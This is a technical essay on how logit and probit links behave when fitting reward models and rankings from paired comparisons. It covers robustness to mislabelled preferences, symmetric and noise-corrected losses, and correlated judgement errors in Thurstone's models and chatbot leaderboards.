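When the options are far apart, the logit loss pulls less than the probit loss on a wrong label but more on a correct one. For a correct label, both pulls are about 0.055 at a margin of +2. At +3 the logit pull is 0.0103 and the probit pull is 0.0044, and at +4 the logit pull is 14 times as large. The logit loss therefore widens the score differences of pairs that the model already orders correctly by a large margin faster than the probit loss does. If training adjusts a single score difference in small steps, widening it from three units to four takes about 7.5 times as many steps under the probit loss as under the logit loss. In the long run, the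 margin grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps under the logit loss, but only to the square root of that logarithm under the probit loss.

### One slip among a hundred labels

To see how these pulls affect a fit, suppose a reward model scores a solution to a mathematics problem as $w$ times its number of correct steps, where $w$ is the only weight to learn. Annotators compare 100 pairs of solutions that differ by one correct step and prefer the solution with more correct steps in 84 of them. On the matched scale, the probit fit gives $w=0.99$ and the logit fit gives $w=0.97$.

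If we add one comparison between solutions that differ by four steps and the annotator presses the wrong button, the probit weight falls to 0.72, a 27 percent drop, and the logit weight to 0.82, a 16 percent drop. If the two solutions differ by eight steps instead, the probit weight falls to 0.42 and the logit weight to 0.68.

Wrong labels also distort the logit weight, because the ceiling on the logit pull applies only to the margin. The pull on the weight is the pull on the margin multiplied by the difference in the feature, so at the ceiling, a mislabelled pair eight steps apart has twice the influence of one four steps apart. *A robust logistic regression model*, a set of University of Edinburgh lecture notes, describes the same weakness in ordinary logistic regression. The model can account for noisy labels by shrinking its weights, but a corrupted example with an extreme input can determine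 the weights in some direction.

The links respond differently to the wrong label in this example because one weight determines the scores in every pair. If annotators compared only A with B, both models would reproduce the observed win rate exactly, so one wrong label among $n$ would change the predicted rate by $1/n$ in both, however strong its pull. The links can respond differently only when the same scores or weights must fit several pairs at once.

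The choice also matters little where annotators often disagree. Their disagreements keep the fitted margins small, and between −1 and +1 the two pulls differ by at most about 10 percent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 training labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6 percent of them differed from the labels that error-free judges would have given. That rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.42 probit units, where the two links are practically interchangeable. The square-root-logarithmic trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit.

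*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) trained reward models with both links on data of this kind. The experiment replaced the win probabilities of 10 to 80 percent of the comparisons with values between 0.4 and 0.6, then tested the models on uncontaminated data. Under both links, regret (the reward lost by acting on the learned model instead of the true one) rose and became more variable as the share of ambiguous comparisons increased. These near coin flips differ from confident mistakes on easy pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about the larger margins in the table.

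Large negative margins should be rare in ordinary preference data, even with some random slips. In the dataset imagined earlier, with normal errors and true score differences whose standard deviation is one probit unit, about 52 labels in every 100,000 contradict a difference of more than two units. If annotators also reverse 5 percent of their answers at random, the number rises to about 274, which is still less than 0.3 percent of the labels. Slips would have more influence in a dataset with many lopsided pairs.

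### A limit on what one comparison can change

Tournesol, an online platform that recommends videos, asks volunteers which of two videos it should recommend more often. Misclicks are common on such sites, so its developers wanted a guarantee that one comparison could not move the scores very far. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, proved one for a family of models in which an answer $r$ can be a simple verdict or a position on a slider. The probability of an answer has the form

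$$p(r\mid s_A-s_B)\;\propto\; f(r)\,e^{\,r(s_A-s_B)},$$

where $f$ is the distribution of answers when the two options are equally good.

The theorem assumes that the scores have independent normal priors with variance $v$, which penalise large scores, and that no answer exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size. If the analyst reports the most probable scores given the prior and the data, adding, removing or changing one comparison moves the list of scores by at most $4\sqrt2\,r_{\max}v$, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Fageot and colleagues call this property Lipschitz-resilience.

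The guarantee holds because the prior adds a penalty to the loss with curvature $1/v$ in every direction. A single comparison can change the slope of the loss only by a limited amount, so it can't move the minimum far against this curvature. The classical Bradley–Terry fit has no prior, so $v$ is infinite and the guarantee doesn't apply.

It doesn't apply to the probit model either. When the only answers are $+1$ and $-1$, the formula gives odds of $e^{2(s_A-s_B)}$, so the log odds are proportional to the score difference. This is the logit model with a different unit. (The paper drops the factor of 2 when it equates this with the usual Bradley–Terry formula, but the slip affects only the unit.) In the probit model the log odds grow roughly like half the square of the difference, which no choice of $f$ can produce.

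The family includes a "Gaussian" model, which is easy to mistake for Thurstone's. It treats each answer as a real number that measures how much better one option is, normally distributed around a multiple of the score difference. Fageot and colleagues find that this model is not resilient, because an annotator could report an arbitrarily large number.

The proof does not carry over directly to the probit model, because one label's pull has no upper limit. A regularised probit fit may still be resilient. Under a normal prior, two scores can be far apart only if many other comparisons keep them apart, and those comparisons also counteract a new label that contradicts them. Some bound may exist, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

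### Why the logit model is not robust either

In *Smoothly Giving up*, Sypherd, Stromberg and colleagues (2023) revisit a small dataset that Philip Long and Rocco Servedio devised in 2008 to make most standard losses fail. Expressed as preferences, the dataset is four comparisons between answers with two features. The feature differences, better answer minus worse, are $(1,0)$, $(0.05,-0.05)$ twice, and $(0.05,0.25)$. A reward that uses only the first feature orders all four pairs correctly.

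Suppose the training data contain two correct copies of this dataset and one with every label reversed. The best logit weights are 0.79 for the first feature and 1.41 for the second. Because the second weight is larger than the first, the model gets both $(0.05,-0.05)$ comparisons wrong, which is half of the original comparisons. The reversed copy of the first comparison keeps the first weight small, while the last comparison increases the second. Fitting the probit model to the same labels gives weights of about 0.49 and 0.89 and the same two mistakes.

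Long and Servedio proved that this can happen to linear models at any positive rate of reversed labels, for a broad class of convex losses that includes the probit and logit losses. A flexible network could fit a separate margin to each of the four comparisons, so it need not fail in this way.

A natural remedy is to use a loss whose pull fades when the margin is very negative. Convex losses cannot do this, because their slope can only stay the same or become steeper as the margin falls. Sypherd and colleagues describe letting the pull fade as "giving up" on a label. They use a family of losses with pull $\sigma(m)^{1-1/\alpha}\,\sigma(-m)$, where $\alpha=1$ gives the logistic loss. At a margin of −4 logit units, the pull is 0.98 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.13 for $\alpha=2$, and it falls to 0.018 as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. This limit is the sigmoid loss, $1-\sigma(m)$, which is the probability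 the model assigns to the opposite label. On Long and Servedio's data, choosing $\alpha$ above 1 lets the fit recover the right order.

### Symmetric losses

The sigmoid loss belongs to a group with a useful property. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ equals the same constant $K$ for every margin. If annotators reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels at random, and $R$ is a model's average loss on correct labels, its average loss on the noisy ones is

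$$(1-\varepsilon)R+\varepsilon(K-R)=(1-2\varepsilon)R+\varepsilon K.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the model with the lowest loss on correct labels also has the lowest expected loss on the noisy ones. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) proves this for classification in general.

One example from Ghosh and colleagues is the "probit loss" $1-\Phi(\beta m)$, which is symmetric and has an adjustable steepness $\beta$. The name is misleading because fitting Thurstone's model by maximum likelihood uses $-\log\Phi(m)$, which is not symmetric. With $\beta=1$, a label at a margin of −4 has a pull of 0.00013 under the symmetric loss and 4.23 under the likelihood loss. A claim that the probit loss tolerates label noise may therefore be true of the loss in that literature but wrong about the probit model.

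*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. The digit in each image determined its reward. The researchers drew labels from the Bradley–Terry model, then reversed a fraction of them. They trained on 10,000 pairs and measured how often the learned reward was higher for the larger digit in 1,000 test pairs. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

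| Loss | Symmetric | No labels reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | no | 89.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Hinge | no | 89.4% | 81.2% | 74.5% | 66.5% | 57.6% |
| Unhinged | yes | 77.7% | 76.9% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 61.6% |
| Ramp | yes | 92.2% | 89.9% | 86.8% | 82.2% | 70.8% |
| Sigmoid | yes | 91.2% | 88.9% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 68.8% |

The unhinged loss is the straight line $1-m$, the hinge loss is the same line cut off at zero, and the ramp loss slopes down between two flat sections. With 40 percent of labels reversed, the logistic loss does little better than guessing, while the ramp and sigmoid losses remain more than 10 points ahead. Symmetry alone does not ensure high accuracy, since the unhinged loss is symmetric but is the least accurate of the five when no labels are reversed.

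These results reflect limited data as well as the losses. Even with 40 percent of labels reversed, the better option wins most comparisons of any given pair. A flexible model trained with the logistic loss on unlimited data should therefore recover the right order, and the paper's theory supports this. In the experiment, the network made a hundred passes over the same 10,000 pairs, so it could probably memorise many of the wrong labels. The logistic loss pulls hardest on labels that a model has not yet learned to reproduce. Nishimori and colleagues did not test the probit loss, but it pulls harder still on contradicting labels, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

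The benefit was smaller in their experiments with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable the trained model makes it than the starting model did, on a logarithmic scale, and puts the margin between two answers' scores into the logistic loss. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, reversing 40 percent of labels lowered the win rate against reference answers from 84.5 to 79.6 percent with DPO and from 85.8 to 82.1 percent with the sigmoid loss. On UltraFeedback, another preference dataset, the win rate fell from 60.3 to 55.5 percent with DPO and from 63.3 to 60.7 percent with the sigmoid loss. Each stage of training made only one pass over the data, which leaves less opportunity to memorise mistakes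 and may explain why wrong labels harmed the logistic loss less here than on the digits.

Training with a symmetric loss may stall, because the gradient also shrinks on correct labels that a half-trained model gets badly wrong. Symmetric losses can also guarantee only order consistency, meaning that the learned reward ranks options as the true reward does. They don't recover the sizes of the differences between rewards, which the logistic loss can do if the logit model is right.

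The guarantee also depends on the kind of mistake. Nishimori and colleagues show that it holds when annotators make more errors for one position than for the other, as when they tend to pick whichever answer appears first. Swapping the order of each pair at random turns the two error rates into a single average flip rate. They also give the example of an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers over an older model's regardless of quality. The argument seems weaker here, because the wrong labels follow a recognizable style, which a reward model can learn to reward under any loss.

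### Building the flip rate into the model

An analyst who wants meaningful score differences can keep either link and allow for mistakes in the likelihood. If annotators reverse a fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels, the probability of an observed label is $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,G(m)$. This is the earlier lapse formula with coin flips on a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of comparisons. A label that contradicts the scores can now come from either a large error in perceived value or a reversed answer. As the margin becomes more negative, a reversed answer becomes far more likely than a large error, and the label's pull fades. In the University of Edinburgh notes' version, extreme outliers have almost no effect on the fit.

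A flip rate of 2 percent is enough to reverse the comparison between the two links:

| Margin (probit units) | Pull, probit with 2% flips | Pull, logit with 2% flips |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.35 | 1.27 |
| −2 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| −4 | 0.006 | 0.086 |

At −3 and −4 the probit model now has the weaker pull, because the thin tail that made a distant upset so damaging also makes a reversed label the obvious explanation. In the mathematics example, where the mislabelled pair is four steps apart, this correction raises the probit weight from 0.72 to 1.05 and the logit weight from 0.82 to 1.03. Both are slightly above the values from the original 100 labels, because the correction also attributes some of the 16 ordinary disagreements to reversed answers. Assuming too high a flip rate would therefore exaggerate the score differences.

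*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also lets reliability vary between labels, giving each comparison its own probability of reporting the true preference. With so many free probabilities, the model could treat any label that contradicts it as unreliable, so the method adds a penalty that confines low reliabilities to the minority of comparisons that fit badly. Several of its results hold for any symmetric increasing link, including the probit, but its main theorem assumes Bradley–Terry.

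Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two other corrections, both of which combine the loss on the observed label, $L(m)$, with the loss on the opposite one, $L(-m)$:

$$L_{\text{smooth}}=(1-\varepsilon)L(m)+\varepsilon L(-m),\qquad L_{\text{unbiased}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(m)-\varepsilon L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The first is label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain. The unbiased loss is designed to equal the loss on the correct labels when averaged over random reversals. For the logistic loss, $L(-m)=L(m)+m$, so each correction shifts every label's pull by a constant. In logit units, smoothing subtracts $\varepsilon$, and the unbiased loss adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

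Neither correction removes the pull of an extreme outlier. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, smoothing reduces the pull at a margin of −4 probit units only from 1.70 to 1.53. Its main effect is on correct labels, which stop pushing the scores apart once the model assigns the label a probability of 90 percent. The unbiased loss increases the pull of both wrong and correct labels, and relies on there being enough correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones.

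If the flip rate and the link are right, the expected loss under the flip-rate likelihood is lowest at the true scores. Chowdhury and colleagues set this likelihood aside because its loss, averaged over reversals, doesn't equal the loss on correct labels, but maximum likelihood doesn't require this equality.

They tested smoothing and the unbiased loss on a task in which a small language model learned to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences, and the researchers reversed 40 percent of the labels at random. Training on correct labels gave an average sentiment score of 0.99. On the noisy labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88, which smoothing lowered to 0.83 and the unbiased loss raised to 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the ordinary loss scored 0.78, which smoothing raised to 0.87 and the unbiased loss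 to 0.94.

The unbiased loss lost this advantage in experiments by Nishimori and colleagues, even though they gave it the exact rate at which they had reversed labels. With 40 percent of labels reversed, it scored 79.7 percent on the Anthropic data, against 79.6 for ordinary DPO, and 55.2 percent on UltraFeedback, against 55.5. One possible reason is that the film-review task used only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. Real preference data already contain disagreements and mistakes, so the rate of added reversals understates the total noise. Even in theory, Chowdhury and colleagues estimate, the correction needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, or 25 times as many at a flip rate of 40 percent.

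Their method extends to the probit model, with similar guarantees if the score differences stay within a fixed range. Outside such a range, the unbiased loss can pull harder as the margin grows, because $L(-m)$ grows with the square of the margin. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, its pull on a correct label falls to 0.36 at a margin of +2 but rises to 0.53 at +4 and keeps rising, whereas under the logit model the pull levels off at 0.21. A flexible reward model could lower either loss indefinitely by spreading the scores, but the probit loss would drive them apart faster and faster, so a developer using it would need to limit the size of the rewards.

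## Errors that are correlated between options

The calculations so far have assumed that the errors in judging different options are independent. This assumption can easily fail for two answers to the same prompt. If both are long and cheerful, an annotator who dislikes cheerfulness will undervalue both, so their errors will be positively correlated. Normal errors can represent this correlation directly through the covariance matrix of a multivariate normal distribution. That would be a good reason to prefer the probit model if the correlations could be estimated from the data.

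### Thurstone's general law

In its complete form, which Thurstone also sets out in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, his law of comparative judgment is

$$s_A-s_B=z_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

Here $z_{AB}$ is $\Phi^{-1}$ of the proportion of judgements that favour A, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two errors, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors within one judgement. The expression under the root is the variance of the error difference.

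With $n$ options there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and therefore as many observed proportions. But every pair also brings its own unknown correlation, before one counts the scores and the spreads. Thurstone distinguished five cases, most of which simplify the equation:

| Case | Setting or assumption | Standard deviation of the error difference |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges each pair many times | $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\sigma_A\sigma_B}$ |
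| II | Many observers judge each pair once | the same |
| III | Errors are uncorrelated | $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$ |
| IV | Errors are uncorrelated and their spreads are similar | about $(\sigma_A+\sigma_B)/\sqrt2$ |
| V | Errors are uncorrelated and their spreads are equal | $\sigma\sqrt2$ |

Case V is the probit model of the earlier sections. Thurstone used it in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* to apply the law to a group of observers. His later paper, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, gives a way to estimate unequal spreads and a criterion for choosing between Cases III and V, both of which set the correlation to zero.

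Suppose that both errors have a standard deviation of 1 and that A scores 0.5 more than B. (This section measures scores in standard deviations of a single error, as Thurstone did.) If the errors are independent, their difference has variance 2 and A wins with probability $\Phi(0.5/\sqrt2)$, or 64 percent. If they correlate at 0.8, the variance falls to 0.4, because the shared part of the errors cancels in the comparison, and A wins 79 percent of the time. But independent errors and a gap of 1.12 would also give 79 percent, so however many times A and B are compared, the results can't show which explanation is right.

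A correlation that is the same for every pair only changes the unit of the scores, because it shrinks all the error differences by the same factor. Uneven correlations can distort the spacing between scores, and this sometimes shows in the win rates. If a third option C has a score 0.5 below B's and an error independent of the other two, A beats C only 76 percent of the time, less often than it beats B, although C is worse than B. Neither the logit model nor Case V can reproduce this pattern, because in both a larger score difference always means a higher win rate.

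### What pairs leave undetermined

The difficulty is most obvious when all options have equal scores. Every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the covariance matrix, so the results contain no information about it.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, proved a more general result for the correlated probit model, which allows any covariance matrix. For any scores and covariances of three or more options, infinitely many other combinations give exactly the same win rate for every pair, even after the analyst has fixed the zero point and the unit.

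The proof uses the fact that a win rate determines only the ratio of the score gap to the standard deviation of the error difference. If all the scores differ, an analyst who knows every ratio exactly can still move the scores slightly without changing their order, then adjust each standard deviation to restore the ratio. If the changes are small enough, the new standard deviations still belong to a valid covariance matrix. If two options have equal scores, their ratio is zero, and the standard deviation of their error difference can change without affecting the win rate.

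The next table compares three models, two of which are probit. In both probit models, every error has a standard deviation of 1. One has independent errors. In the other, the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.36, those of B and C have a correlation of −0.44, and those of A and C are uncorrelated.

| Model | Scores of A, B, C | A beats B | B beats C | A beats C | A best of three | B best | C best |
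|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit, independent | 1, 0.5, 0 | 63.8% | 63.8% | 76.0% | 54.9% | 30.1% | 15.0% |
| Probit, correlated | 1, 0.6, 0 | 63.8% | 63.8% | 76.0% | 50.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit | 1.13, 0.57, 0 | 63.8% | 63.8% | 75.7% | 52.9% | 30.0% | 17.0% |

The two probit models give the same probabilities for every pair, even though B lies halfway between A and C in one and closer to A in the other. Paired comparisons therefore determine neither the spacing of the scores nor the correlations. They still determine the order of the scores, because a positive ratio always means a positive score gap.

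The MIT News article *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences, it pays to consider “the power of three”* reports that two-way comparisons cannot give any information about correlations. This is true only when the scores are equal. When they all differ, an analyst who knew their relative spacing from another source could use the pairs to calculate the variance of every error difference. With $n$ options, the spacing has $n-2$ free numbers, which the pairs leave undetermined. For ten options, that is 8 of the 53 unknowns. Pairs can therefore constrain the covariances considerably without determining them, although the calculation is unstable for options with nearly equal scores, because it divides one very small number by another.

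### What a third option reveals

Best-of-three data record which of three options a judge considers best. Return to three options with equal scores and unit spreads, and let the errors of A and B have correlation $\rho$ while C's error is independent. C wins if it beats both of the others, which has probability

$$P(C\text{ is best})=\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{1+\rho}{2}\right).$$

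With independent errors, C wins 33 percent of the time. With $\rho=0.8$, C wins 43 percent of the time, and A and B each win about 29 percent. When judges undervalue A, they tend to undervalue B as well, so C often beats both. Each pair compared on its own still splits 50–50. If the true correlation is 0.8, it can be estimated from C's share of wins in 400 choices of the best of the three options, with a standard error of about 0.14, provided that the equal scores and spreads are known.

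Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the probabilities of all rankings of three options determine the scores and covariances, apart from the conventions discussed below. The argument is easiest to follow geometrically. A's error minus C's error equals A's error minus B's, plus B's error minus C's. The standard deviations of these three differences can therefore be drawn as the sides of a triangle, and the correlations between the differences determine its angles.

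An analyst first converts the three pairwise win rates into ratios with $\Phi^{-1}$. With these ratios fixed, the chance that C beats both A and B rises steadily with the correlation between the two error differences that involve C. The observed chance therefore identifies that correlation, which gives one angle of the triangle. Repeating this for A and B gives the other two angles. The three angles fix the triangle's shape but not its size. Multiplying each side by its ratio then gives the score gaps in the same unit as the sides.

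With more than three options, the triangle for A, B and C shares a side with the triangle for A, B and D. Giving that side the same length in both triangles puts them on one scale, and the analyst can connect the remaining triangles in the same way.

Best-of-three answers about a single set of three options can't alone determine the four unknowns, two for the scores and two for the triangle's shape, because the winning shares give only two independent numbers. Pairwise comparisons of the same options add three more. Full rankings of the three options contain the same information, as MIT News notes. An annotator could provide a ranking by choosing the best answer and then the better of the remaining two.

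Even complete rankings cannot show whether two options are similar or the third is divisive. In the example with $\rho=0.8$, suppose the correlation between A and B comes from a shared error component with variance 0.8. Subtracting this component from the perceived values of all three options leaves their ranking unchanged. A and B then have independent errors with variance 0.2, and C has an independent error with variance 1.8. A model with uncorrelated errors, in which C's error has three times the standard deviation of the others, therefore makes the same predictions for every pair and every ranking. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues choose one version by requiring the errors to sum to zero, so any correlation they report partly reflects this convention.

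### How much data the estimator needs

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues turn the proof into an estimator by estimating the triangle for each of many sets of three options and then combining the results. Using every set would be wasteful, since 100 options form 161,700 sets of three but only 4,950 pairs. The number of sets they use grows roughly with the square of the number of options instead of the cube.

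They prove that it estimates every score and covariance to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of rankings is at least

$$N = C\,n^2\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,\gamma^{-24}\,\log(n/\delta)\,\log^6\!\big(n/(\gamma\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is a lower limit on the probability of every possible ranking of any three options. If one option almost never beats another, some rankings almost never occur and there is little evidence about the corresponding correlations.

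The term $\gamma^{-24}$ makes the formula useless for planning a study. With three equal options and independent errors, each ranking has probability one sixth, so the term is $6^{24}$, or nearly $5 \times 10^{18}$. The sample size actually needed is probably far smaller, because proofs of this kind add up worst cases. The factor $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ is more informative. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also show that no estimator can avoid it, because each pair of options must appear together often enough for its covariance to be estimated.

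Quadratic growth is manageable for a leaderboard of a hundred chatbots but not for a reward model, where the options are individual answers to individual prompts. A developer would have to predict covariances from the features of the answers. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues try something similar with films by fitting a linear model to a language model's numerical representations of film descriptions, but the sample bounds don't cover this version.

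### Does modelling correlation improve predictions?

In their main experiment, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues took six options that a person had ranked or rated, gave each model the order of four, and used it to predict which of the other two the person preferred. A model with correlations can make use of that order, whereas the logit model makes the same prediction for everyone. The researchers fitted all these models by maximum likelihood, so the experiment tests the value of best-of-three data rather than the estimator in the proof. The table gives median accuracies for some of the data sets, using models that treat each film, joke or sushi as a separate item.

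| Data | Logit | Probit from pairs | Probit from best-of-three data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal scores, covariances of ±1 | 50% | 50% | 79% |
| Simulated, random scores, covariances of ±1 | 79% | 95% | 95% |
| Simulated, random scores, independent errors | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Sushi, everyone ranked every item | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens, films with over 50,000 ratings | 59% | 55% | 59% |
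| Netflix, films with over 150,000 ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

With equal scores, the correlated probit model learned nothing useful from pairs. With random scores and the same kind of covariances, it predicted as accurately from pairs as from best-of-three data, so the information missing from pairs apparently didn't matter for that task. When the errors were independent, the model fitted correlations to the pairs that did not exist and did worse than logit.

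The real data show the same harm. The probit model fitted to pairs was one to five points less accurate than logit in this selection. Fitting it to best-of-three data removed this disadvantage, but it clearly beat logit only on the sushi rankings, by only two points. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues explain that differences in average popularity dominate these data sets. Knowing that a film is widely liked is enough to predict most of what their models can predict.

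The estimated correlations are nevertheless plausible. *Spider-Man* and its sequel correlate at 0.56 in the Netflix data, and *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor* at −0.41.

Correlations may be more useful for choosing a set of options than for predicting individual preferences. A second option adds little to a set if it appeals to the same people as the first. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used the sushi models to find the menu of each size that maximised the expected value of a person's favourite item on it. The best single item under all the models was fatty tuna. For two items, the logit model's menu added ordinary tuna, while the menu from the probit model fitted to best-of-three data paired a tuna (the paper is inconsistent about which) with sea urchin, which people tend either to love or to dislike. In the test group, more people found their favourite sushi on the probit model's menus of two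 and three items than on the logit model's.

### Correlation in logit models

The standard logit model cannot produce the 43 percent share for C. It assumes that the errors are independent Gumbel variables, so the probability of choosing option $i$ from a set is $e^{s_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{s_j}$ over the set. The sum cancels in the ratio of two options' probabilities, so their odds are $e^{s_i-s_j}$ regardless of the other options. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and Luce's Choice Axiom requires it.

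In a 1960 review, the economist Gerard Debreu raised a well-known objection to how the logit model treats near-duplicates. Suppose travellers are equally likely to choose a red bus or a blue one. If a second company adds an identical red bus, the share choosing blue should stay at one half, but the logit model reduces it to one third. The model gives sensible answers when every option is duplicated, as in Yellott's example of coffee, tea and milk, but not when only one is. The same problem arises when an annotator chooses among three answers, two of which are nearly identical.

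Switching to independent normal errors would not help much. With three equal options, they also give each option a probability of one third. In the earlier table, the odds of A over B under the independent probit model are 1.76 in the pair and 1.82 when C is available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives fails only slightly. The correlation matters much more than the shape of the errors. Suppose an analyst knows the pairwise win rates exactly and uses the same 20-to-1 standard as for the chains of three options. In that table, the analyst would need on average about 1,900 best-of-three answers to tell the independent probit model from logit, but only about 430 to tell it from the correlated probit model. In the example with $\rho=0.8$, about 150 answers would be enough to reject independent errors.

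Yellott worked out when different error distributions can be told apart. He held the distributions fixed and examined whether two models can produce the same probabilities as the scores vary. Among models with independent and identically distributed errors, no other distribution can duplicate all of the normal's predictions for pairs. The same is not true of the Gumbel, as an earlier section explained. With three options, any two familiar distributions can be told apart. Yellott constructed an exception in a later note, and *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking* (Yellott, 1980) reports that for any number of options there are two artificial distributions that give the same probabilities up to that number and differ only when another option is added.

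Yellott also proved that complete rankings don't distinguish such models any better than choices of the best option from every possible subset. This also holds when errors depend on one another, by a theorem of Strauss. Rankings are useful in practice because a single answer provides several choices at once.

However, rankings expose the skew of Gumbel errors. Suppose A beats B and C 80 percent of the time each, while B and C are equal. If judges pick the best option first and then the better of the remaining two, the logit model gives the order A, B, C a probability of 33.3 percent. If they pick the worst first and the logit model describes those choices too, the same order has a probability of 35.6 percent. Normal errors are symmetric, so both procedures give the same probability. Yellott found by computer search that the difference between the two procedures for three options never exceeds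 five percentage points, which he considered practically impossible to detect.

Gumbel errors can also be correlated. The nested logit model divides the options into groups and applies the logit formula to the choice of a group and again to the choice within it. If A and B form a group with parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the group as a whole has the value

$$\lambda\log\!\left(e^{s_A/\lambda}+e^{s_B/\lambda}\right).$$

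When all three scores are zero, C's share is $1/(1+2^\lambda)$. It equals one third at $\lambda=1$, where the errors are independent, and approaches one half as $\lambda$ falls to zero. At $\lambda=0.42$ the share is 43 percent, the same as in the correlated probit example, and the errors of A and B have a correlation of $1-\lambda^2$, or 0.82. The analyst has to know the groups or discover them. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite a result that the number of statistical tests needed to discover them grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options.

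Mixed logit is more flexible. It adds a random taste to each option's score, lets these tastes be correlated, and averages the logit formula over their distribution:

$$P(i)=\int \frac{e^{s_i+a_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+a_j}}\,dF(a).$$

If the tastes $a$ are normal, mixed logit is a correlated probit model with added Gumbel noise. McFadden and Train showed in 2000 that as the Gumbel noise shrinks, the model approaches the random utility model defined by the tastes alone. Mixed logit can therefore approximate a correlated probit model as closely as desired, and the Gumbel noise keeps the formula inside the integral simple.

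So an analyst who has only pairs gains little by assuming normal errors. The probit model can represent any pattern of correlation, but pairs are not enough to identify the right one, and trying to estimate it usually made predictions worse in the experiments above. The equal-score example also applies to nested and mixed logit with symmetric tastes, since every pair again splits 50–50. With best-of-three answers and pairs, both families can represent correlated errors, and the amount of computation needed for fitting becomes important, because choice probabilities in a probit model with many options have no simple formula. Errors shared across one annotator's answers are a separate problem, since they link different comparisons rather than the options within one.

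### Correlations between chatbots on a leaderboard

One attempt to estimate correlations from pairs uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, analysed 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 chatbots, covering 3,455 different pairs. They put Thurstone's ratio into the logistic curve:

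$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average score of chatbot $i$ and $v_{ij}$ is the variance of the error difference. The formula applies Thurstone's correction for correlated errors without using the normal curve.

An unrestricted covariance matrix for 129 chatbots would have 8,385 entries to estimate. Ameli and colleagues instead give each chatbot its own error variance and add a small number of shared factors. With three factors, the model has 645 parameters, compared with 129 for plain Bradley–Terry. They fix the zero point of the scores and of the factors, and the overall scale of the variances.

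The covariances improved the fit only slightly. Without ties, the average loss per vote fell from 0.6351 for Bradley–Terry to 0.6346 when each chatbot had its own variance and 0.6342 with three factors. Over roughly 1.09 million decisive votes, the three-factor model improves the log-likelihood by about 980 units in total, using 516 extra parameters. This larger model would score better than Bradley–Terry under Akaike's criterion, which penalises complexity by subtracting one unit per parameter, but worse under the stricter Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts about seven units per parameter for this many votes.

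Adding covariances also changed the rankings. Ameli and colleagues ranked chatbots with 30 statistical models and found that the rankings were highly correlated, varying less for the top chatbots than for those lower down. When they grouped the models by how similar their rankings were, the models with covariances formed separate clusters from those without. This comparison doesn't show which rankings are better.

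Ameli and colleagues also sorted the top 100 chatbots into tiers. ChatGPT-4o and an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro formed the top tier, and the other 98 fell into several tiers below. They measured the distance between chatbots by the ratio $(\mu_i-\mu_j)/\sqrt{v_{ij}}$, which is the log odds of the predicted result. The paired comparisons determine these ratios, so the identification theorem does not undermine the tiers. But the ratios contain the score differences, so the tiers follow the ranking, as expected, and provide little evidence about which chatbots have similar strengths and weaknesses.

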